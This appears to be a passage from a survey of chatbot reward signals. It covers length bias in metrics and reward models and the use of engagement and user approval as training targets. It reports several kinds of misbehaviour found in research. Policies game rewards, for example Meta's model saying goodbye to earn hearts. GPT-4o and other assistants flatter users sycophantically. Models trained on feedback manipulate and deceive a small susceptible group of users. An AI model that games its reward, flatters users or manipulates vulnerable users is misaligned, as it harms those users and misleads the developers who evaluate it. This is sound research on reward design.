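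### Short replies on Twitter

Lowe and colleagues wrote that people tend to rate short replies higher than long ones, because short replies are often generic and suit almost any conversation. To keep ADEM from learning this preference, they grouped its training replies by length and rating, then repeated replies from some groups so that length would no longer help predict the rating.

The one figure they gave in support is puzzling, because a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating in their test data would mean that people rated longer replies higher. They may have dropped a minus sign. But about a quarter of the replies were newly written by crowd workers, whom the researchers had told to avoid one-word answers and write more, and these replies received the highest ratings on average. So ratings in this data may really have risen with length, whatever people prefer in general.

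The rebalancing may not have worked completely either. ADEM sometimes gave high scores to short replies that had nothing to do with the conversation, and Lowe and colleagues suspected it did so because the replies were short. They suggested removing all information about length from the numbers that represent each reply.

### A minimum of twenty tokens

Three years later, Facebook's researchers found a strong preference for longer replies. BlenderBot, the chatbot described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, searched for highly probable replies, which tend to be short. Its replies averaged 9.5 tokens, compared with 18.0 when two people chatted. The researchers therefore stopped the model from ending a reply before a minimum length, then used ACUTE-EVAL on self-chats to see which setting people preferred.

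| Minimum length in tokens | Wins against the same model with no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |

The result held when people chatted with the bot. When BlenderBot's replies had to be at least 20 tokens long, it beat Meena in 75% of comparisons, but without that minimum the two bots tied. When readers compared BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people, they preferred BlenderBot's 49% of the time with the minimum and 21% without it.

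This doesn't show that the readers were biased. The researchers think the minimum length forced the model to give more detail. People who chatted with the version that gave longer replies also wrote longer messages (16.3 tokens versus 11.3), which may be a sign of interest. A minimum of 40 did no better than 20, and the researchers warned that a bot whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not listen.

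### How much of the reward was length?

Early RLHF researchers noticed that replies got longer and mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined it directly in *A Long Way to Go*, training 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD).

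"A Long Way to Go" grouped replies by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much training raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among replies of similar length, so 98% of the gain came from longer replies.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The last three rows of the table show how often a model judge preferred each version's replies to the starting model's.

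| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight untrained replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences. The replies were judged by prompted language models, which may favour long replies but did not judge by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while replies from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won more often than they lost. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference.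 Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that has to write more without drifting far from that model may add description instead. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The 2% is also less certain than it looks, because replies before and after training on WebGPT differed so much in length that few groups contained both. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

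The preference data only slightly favoured longer replies, which had won 56% of the time in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet when the reward models scored eight replies to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. A weak tendency in the data had become the reward models' main criterion. Singhal and colleagues found that much of the data was hard for the models to learn from, and that in most of the easy examples the longer reply had won.

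Rebalancing the data, as Lowe's team had done for ADEM, had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer replies won no more often than shorter ones, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to little better than chance. The Stack reward model's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained against it wrote much shorter replies, which the judge preferred to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

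### Setting the length term to zero

A developer can also leave the judge alone and correct its verdicts afterwards. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions, has a model judge compare each chatbot's replies with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a chatbot's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

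P(m beats b) = sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

Here m is the chatbot and b is the baseline. The θ terms stand for their general quality, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently. Δ is the difference in length between the two replies, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so each extra word counts for less than the one before. The corrected win rate comes from the same formula with the length term set to zero.

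Suppose a chatbot is slightly better than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = 0.1), the judge favors longer replies (φ = 0.6), and each of the chatbot's replies is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the sum is 0.1 + 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.1 + 0.46 = 0.56, which gives a raw win rate of 64%. Removing the length term as well leaves 0.1, a win rate of 52%.

Those invented numbers are close to a real case. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary replies. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9%. The correction changed these figures to 51.6% and 41.9%, which removed most of the advantage of asking for detail but still left the concise replies about eight points below 50%.

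Across 38 chatbots, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = .07). This suggests that length influenced the model judge more than it influenced Arena's visitors. The increase can't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because visitors may favour longer replies as well.

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a chatbot's weaker replies down to a few characters and leaving alone the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. In a test with GPT-4's replies, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a constraint that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

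They note that the same regression can include other features, such as whether a reply contains a list. Chatbot Arena's style control uses this principle on people's votes. It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …),

where each d is the difference between the two replies in one feature, such as their length or their number of headings, and each β is that feature's estimated effect on the vote. The style-controlled rating depends only on θ, which amounts to assuming that the two replies look alike.

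### When the extra words are useful

Both corrections can remove real differences in quality. A better reply is often longer because it contains more, and a regression that attributes its advantage to length scores it too low. If visitors vote for lists because lists are easier to read, style control removes a real advantage.

A regression can overstate a reward model's length bias when longer replies also contain more useful content. In an invented example, an answer about a medicine can gain 30 words either from a warning that readers need or from padding. The reward model adds 0.6 points for the warning and 0.01 points for every word, regardless of content. Among ordinary replies, half of the longer ones contain the warning and half are padded. The longer replies therefore score 0.6 points higher on average (0.3 from the warning and 0.3 from length), so the regression estimates the effect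 of length as 0.02 points per word, twice the true bias.

| Value of the extra 30 words | Warning | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| To the reader | 0.6 | 0 |
| According to the reward model | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| After subtracting 0.02 per word | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| After subtracting 0.01 per word | 0.6 | 0 |

The regression can't find the right figure from these replies because its inputs don't show which ones contain the warning. A researcher can find it by writing pairs of replies that contain the same information, with one reply padded. The 0.3-point difference between their scores is due to length alone. The researcher can then use pairs in which the added words contain the warning to test whether the corrected reward model still gives higher scores for content.

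### Same answer, more words

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length and for four other features: list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. To test length, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one, rewrite the answer to be longer without changing anything else, and then rewrite the long version to be shorter. They compared only the two rewrites, so that any other traces of rewriting would appear in both.

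Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while the majority of three human raters preferred it only 33.7% of the time. Reward models and people mostly agreed about lists, however. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Without the human ratings, the models' preference for lists would have looked like a large bias.

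The control was imperfect. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise is lengthened partly by adding facts, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day. Raters also found these pairs hard to judge. The three raters reached a clear majority on 89 of the 100 pairs, but the published agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on only 14 of those. Random disagreement pulls a preference towards 50%, so it can't explain why raters chose the longer version so rarely, but it does limit how closely any reward model could match their choices on individual pairs.

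Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models' length bias. They had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected reply in existing preference pairs and trained the reward models on 1,000 of the new pairs. This reduced the models' preference for longer versions by 15.2 percentage points and left their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost unchanged. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the test was too small to show that the models agreed with people more. Since the lengthened reply is rejected in every new pair, too much of this training could bias a reward model against long replies.

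### Reward models that prefer brevity

Something like that seems to have happened to several newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer can be made much longer and still be correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

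None of the five passed. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, could barely tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was also the wordy one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies, did worse when the correct answer was wordy and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead. A reader may find 477 words too long for a school problem, but a correct answer of that length is still better than a short wrong one.

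On ordinary replies, one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave higher rewards to longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This may be because longer replies contain more useful content. The controlled answers show that, at least in mathematics, the model already penalises length too much. A developer who saw only the correlation would conclude that the model favours length and add another penalty.

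Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models from the inside. They averaged a model's internal state over the wordy correct answers and over the concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the internal state h before the model calculated its reward:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This can correct a bias in either direction. It reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 and raised Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the bias made little practical difference when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, where the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

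The bias was already weak in that setting. Across 64 replies to the same everyday prompt, the five reward models' scores had an average absolute correlation with length of 0.10. Singhal's reward models had averaged between 0.55 and 0.72 on a similar measure. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models writing the replies were different, but it suggests that length influences reward models much less than it did in 2023. A policy may still find and exploit a small bias over a long training run. Fein and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train a policy.

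### What a length penalty moves

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train policies. They used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model for a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens / 100).

With the weight on the length penalty, λ, set to 4 or 8, replies became shorter, as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly in its own words, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy were the same as before training, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF itself. The penalty may have made the policy express more confidence by discouraging caveats, which add words.

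This experiment used one small policy and a blunt penalty, applied to a reward model that already gave padded mathematics replies lower scores. Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of replies, but a policy trained with the corrected reward model will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that, on the fixed set, a correction that works can produce exactly the same results as one that shifts the policy towards another flaw or makes its replies worse, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell these cases apart. They recommend testing a correction by using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or training, with at least two different starting models, and measuring how confidence, sycophancy and correctness change along with length.

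## What happens when engagement or user approval is the target?

Developers can reward or penalise the length of a whole conversation as well as the length of a reply. PARADISE lowered a system's score for every turn, since someone who phones about a train wants a short call. The designers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014, treated extra turns as a sign of success. In an example from Shum, He and Li's *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), a user asks XiaoIce for the time. It first replies with something related to the question, gives the time only later, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

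Engagement metrics (turns per session and return visits, for example) measure how much people use a system. Developers can also count signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up. All of these come from ordinary users instead of paid raters, and companies have used them both to compare chatbots and to train them.

### XiaoIce's turns per session

A companion chatbot has no task to complete, and a Turing test doesn't show whether people will still want to talk to it next month. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, therefore measured XiaoIce by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting. They averaged it over millions of users and one to six months, because a bot can prolong a single chat with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" but few people would return to it. A skill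 such as controlling the lights shortens the session but gives the user a reason to come back.

Averaging CPS over months doesn't remove the problem, because users who leave stop counting toward the average. Suppose 100 people each chat once a day, half of them for 4 turns and half for 20. CPS is 12. If the users with 4-turn chats leave, CPS rises to 20, although the bot has lost half its users. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal the loss. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that in search and other information systems, turns per session is a short-term signal and sessions per user is the long-term one.

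XiaoIce's conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in 2016. It stayed there for two more versions while active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues point out that 23 is far above the 9 turns they measured in conversations between people. That is weak evidence that XiaoIce was better company, because people also stop talking when they have said what they wanted to say.

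One of the chats that XiaoIce's designers present as a success begins with an exhausted user, stuck waiting for a late train, who says good night in her first message. XiaoIce answers that it isn't sleepy yet, she admits that she isn't either, and they continue for more than 30 turns. XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation lasted over 29 hours and 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the designers limited each session to 30 minutes, and XiaoIce could suggest going to bed to someone who wanted to start a long chat at 2 a.m. The designers also worried that people might become addicted to a companion with a more perfect personality than any human. Their metric would have counted the extra turns as success, so they needed separate rules to limit long chats.

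### The Alexa Prize

In 2017 Amazon held the first Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "socialbots" that people could talk to through Amazon's Echo speakers. To win the grand prize, a bot had to hold conversations of at least 20 minutes with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, according to *Athena 2.0* (2021). At the end of the 2018 semifinals, the median conversation lasted only 128 seconds, although that was 53% longer than a year earlier, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). Many people had started a socialbot by accident and left after a turn or two, so the median is a poor measure of how the bots did with users who wanted to chat.

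After each conversation, Alexa asked users how they felt about speaking with the bot again. *Sounding Board* (2018) reports a month of answers for the bot that won in 2017. Users rated 43% of the conversations that had lasted at least three turns, so we don't know what they thought of the other 57%. The ratings averaged 3.65 out of 5. Of the rated conversations, 40% received a 5 and 23% received a 1 or 2.

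These ratings were good enough to compare bots. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the public's ranking of 15 socialbots and the judges' ranking. Individual conversations were much harder to score. A model trained on 60,000 rated conversations predicted users' ratings with a correlation of only 0.35.

Researchers disagreed about whether longer conversations were better. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) found that no simple measure correlated with ratings better than the number of turns, but warned that rewarding turns could encourage redundant, annoying replies. A long conversation can also mean that the bot keeps misunderstanding, but *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) dismissed this possibility after checking randomly chosen conversations. The same study asked more than 2,000 users to rate specifically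 how engaging the bots were, and they gave significantly lower ratings than ordinary users did.

*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) used conversation length instead of the ratings, which the researchers considered too noisy. They chose length because longer conversations contained more turns in which the user said something positive. But longer conversations have more turns of every kind. If users praised the bot in 5% of turns regardless of quality, a 40-turn chat would average two compliments and a 10-turn chat 0.5. Length would then correlate with praise even if it had nothing to do with satisfaction.

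### More return visits from shorter chats

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, went further and trained reward models on what its users did. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) drew on 50 million partial conversations from the app. They labelled a reply as good if the user carried on talking, did not regenerate the reply, or both. They trained a small language model to predict the label, and the app used it as the reward model for best-of-4 sampling.

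In a 30-day experiment, the researchers randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three such reward models or to the same chatbot without one. The table shows the change compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
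| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most increased return visits least. The model that predicted regeneration hardly affected length but brought back twice as many additional users. That difference is probably real, given a margin of about 4.5 percentage points on each retention figure, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. One explanation is that people regenerate a reply when something is wrong with it, but may continue a conversation for many reasons, including to correct the bot.

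Star ratings were less useful. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Predicting whether a reply would get at least two or three stars worked better, lengthening conversations by 9 to 10%. Conversation length also depended on things other than the replies, since adding a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter.

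Irvine and colleagues' paper is unfinished, with an "X" in place of several results. The optimisation was also mild, because best-of-4 stays close to the original chatbot and they had not yet trained a policy on the reward. They considered engagement and entertainment the critical qualities in a social chatbot, and did not investigate whether the people who stayed were better off.

### Hearts and goodbyes

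Meta trained a policy on its users' reactions. People who use its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with return visits. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of replies given a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

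The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score closely tracked the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three weights for the hearts reward on real users.

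| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In one example at a weight of 0.1, the model said goodbye to a user who had just greeted it. At 0.3, it said goodbye at every turn to someone typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A 28% increase in hearts is only 28 more per 100,000 messages, while "bye" appeared in about 2,100 more of those messages.

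Rewarding hearts taught the policy to end chats, and rewarding turns might have taught it to prolong them. In either case, a policy can raise its score without being more useful. The reward model for hearts also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but the safety score still fell. They write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness in the version that received the most hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

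### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving user memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

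Changes that pass separate tests can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.7, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.7 higher than the candid one. With a weight of 0.25, either signal alone adds 0.175 to the flattering reply's relative score, which isn't enough to close the gap of 0.3. Both together add 0.35, so the flattering reply wins. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

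The automatic tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

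The company changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night after release and restored an earlier version of the model over the next day or so. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over poor behaviour even when A/B test results were good. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

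Later reporting suggests that return visits mattered too. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had thought the model too eager to keep conversations going, but lost the argument once A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

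*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with a chatbot that seemed to understand them. If those conversations were already a result of sycophancy, the reward signal added in April can't have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

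### Why people reward agreement

Researchers had anticipated the problem. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often went along with a user who attributed a poem to the wrong poet. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

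Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and used the results to predict which reply the raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

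Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling with it reduced others. The language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model was at most part of the cause.

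In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families for one kind of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects. Base models rarely did this, but every version with further training did. That training includes imitation of example replies as well as preference optimisation, so the result doesn't single out reward models as the cause.

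The raters in Sharma's misconception test did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had less reason to welcome agreement than users who ask about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

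In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. In another, 804 people read a made-up conflict and one reply to it, and answered as if they were the user. The table compares the sycophantic version with the non-sycophantic one, based on ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Own conflict, live chat | Made-up conflict |
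|---|---|---|
| Belief that the user was in the right | +25% | +62% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | −28% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues say this is because people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed without having to change anything. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view, so they gave the user less reason to doubt the advice. That other person may suffer much of the harm but does not rate the reply.

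The study measured what people intended to do, which might differ from what they did. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each story, so some participants may have been in the right, as they believed. But the ratings show why a reward based on approval would favour this kind of reply. If users rate it higher in quality, trust it more and plan to come back, then ratings, thumbs and return visits all favour it, and a developer can't use one of these measures to catch the fault in another.

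### Different treatment for a few users

A policy trained on approval might treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive in ways that earned positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

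This behavior would barely show up in averages. If approval among the susceptible 2% rose from 50% to 100% and nothing else changed, average approval would rise by one percentage point, and an A/B test would record a small improvement. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. To find the problem, a developer would have to look separately at the users most at risk. These results come from simulated users, and they don't show how often commercial chatbots behave this way, if any do.

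### What use can and can't reveal

Paid raters have faults too. Han and colleagues argue that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, while real users have different goals and values. Irvine and colleagues add that raters can find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are. Unlike a typical RLHF rater, a user who regenerates a reply took part in the whole conversation and wanted a better reply. Economists infer what people want from what they do, and call this revealed preference. User data are also plentiful. At Chai, each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice the benefit of making the reward model ten times larger.

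What the behaviour reveals depends on the signal, however, because each one can rise for a bad reason as well as a good one.

| Signal | A good reason for it to rise | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | The user enjoys the chat | The bot misunderstands or holds back the answer |
| Return visits | The bot was useful last time | The user has come to depend on it |
| Hearts and thumbs-up | The reply solved the problem | The reply flattered the user or said goodbye |

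Return visits are harder to raise with tricks than session length, as XiaoIce's designers argued and Chai's experiment tends to confirm, but they don't show whether people are glad of the time they spent. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. In early 2026, people who found the newer model colder protested OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o altogether. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026), and usage records can't show how many of them found that it suited them and how many had become dependent.

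Regret often comes later than any of these signals. Someone who sends an angry letter with a chatbot's encouragement may give the advice a thumbs-up on Monday and wish by Friday that they hadn't sent it. A developer who wanted to measure that regret would have to ask on Friday, when fewer people will answer and many will have forgotten which reply persuaded them. The answer would also be harder to turn into a reward for one reply in a long conversation. Quick signals are much easier to train on, which helps explain why developers use them even when they say they care about the long term.

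### What developers promise and what the law requires

When OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction, it did not explain how it would measure this. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company said that it doesn't judge success by time spent and cares more about whether people have done what they came to do. It also treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter users or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who does them good. Neither document gives the weights of the signals used in training, so outsiders can't check how closely the rewards match these aims.

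Early laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate what users see. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, a much looser limit than XiaoIce's 30 minutes. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a similar procedure for users at risk, and a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Neither law bans using engagement as a training reward. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

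Regulators have begun to ask about training incentives through subpoenas. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention, child safety and other matters, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

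## Does a score that agrees with people make a good training signal?

Before developers rely on a score, they usually compare it with human judgements not used to build it. A score that passes is suitable for comparing replies like those in the test. Whether it is also suitable for training depends on how the test measures agreement and which replies it includes.

### Ways to measure agreement

A response-level test compares the score with people's ratings one reply at a time. A system-level test averages both over all of a chatbot's replies, then checks whether the score ranks the chatbots as people do. The system-level test is easier to pass because averaging cancels out much of the random error. If the quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1 and the score adds random error with a standard deviation of 3, the response-level correlation is only 0.32. Averaging 1,000 replies per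 chatbot reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.09. If the chatbots' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the system-level correlation is then 0.95.

Averaging reduces scoring errors less in training than in evaluation. A reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same reply, so a policy can learn to write replies that the model overrates.

Researchers who test dialogue metrics mostly report correlations, while those who test reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. Without ties, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 66% is a tau of 0.32. The choice of measure can change which score seems best. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a translation metric called CometKiwi ranks third by Spearman correlation and ninth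 by Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two replies' rewards. A reward model is calibrated if raters choose reply A 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%. Multiplying all its rewards by ten turns a gap of 1.0 into a gap of 10, which raises the prediction from 73% to 99.995%. Accuracy stays the same, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, worsens from 0.20 to 0.27. In training, multiplying the rewards by ten changes the best policy just as dividing the weight of the KL penalty by ten would.

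### Five test sets, five winners

In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 metrics on ten collections of rated dialogue. Until then, researchers had mostly tested each new metric on different data. The table shows response-level Pearson correlations for five metrics on five of the collections. USR is one of the metrics Deriu and colleagues later trained BlenderBot against. GRADE tracks how the topic changes, USL-H combines checks of grammar, sense and likelihood, and DEB was trained on irrelevant replies written to look relevant. BERTScore compares a reply with a reference using context-dependent word embeddings.

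| Metric | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| USL-H | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GRADE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

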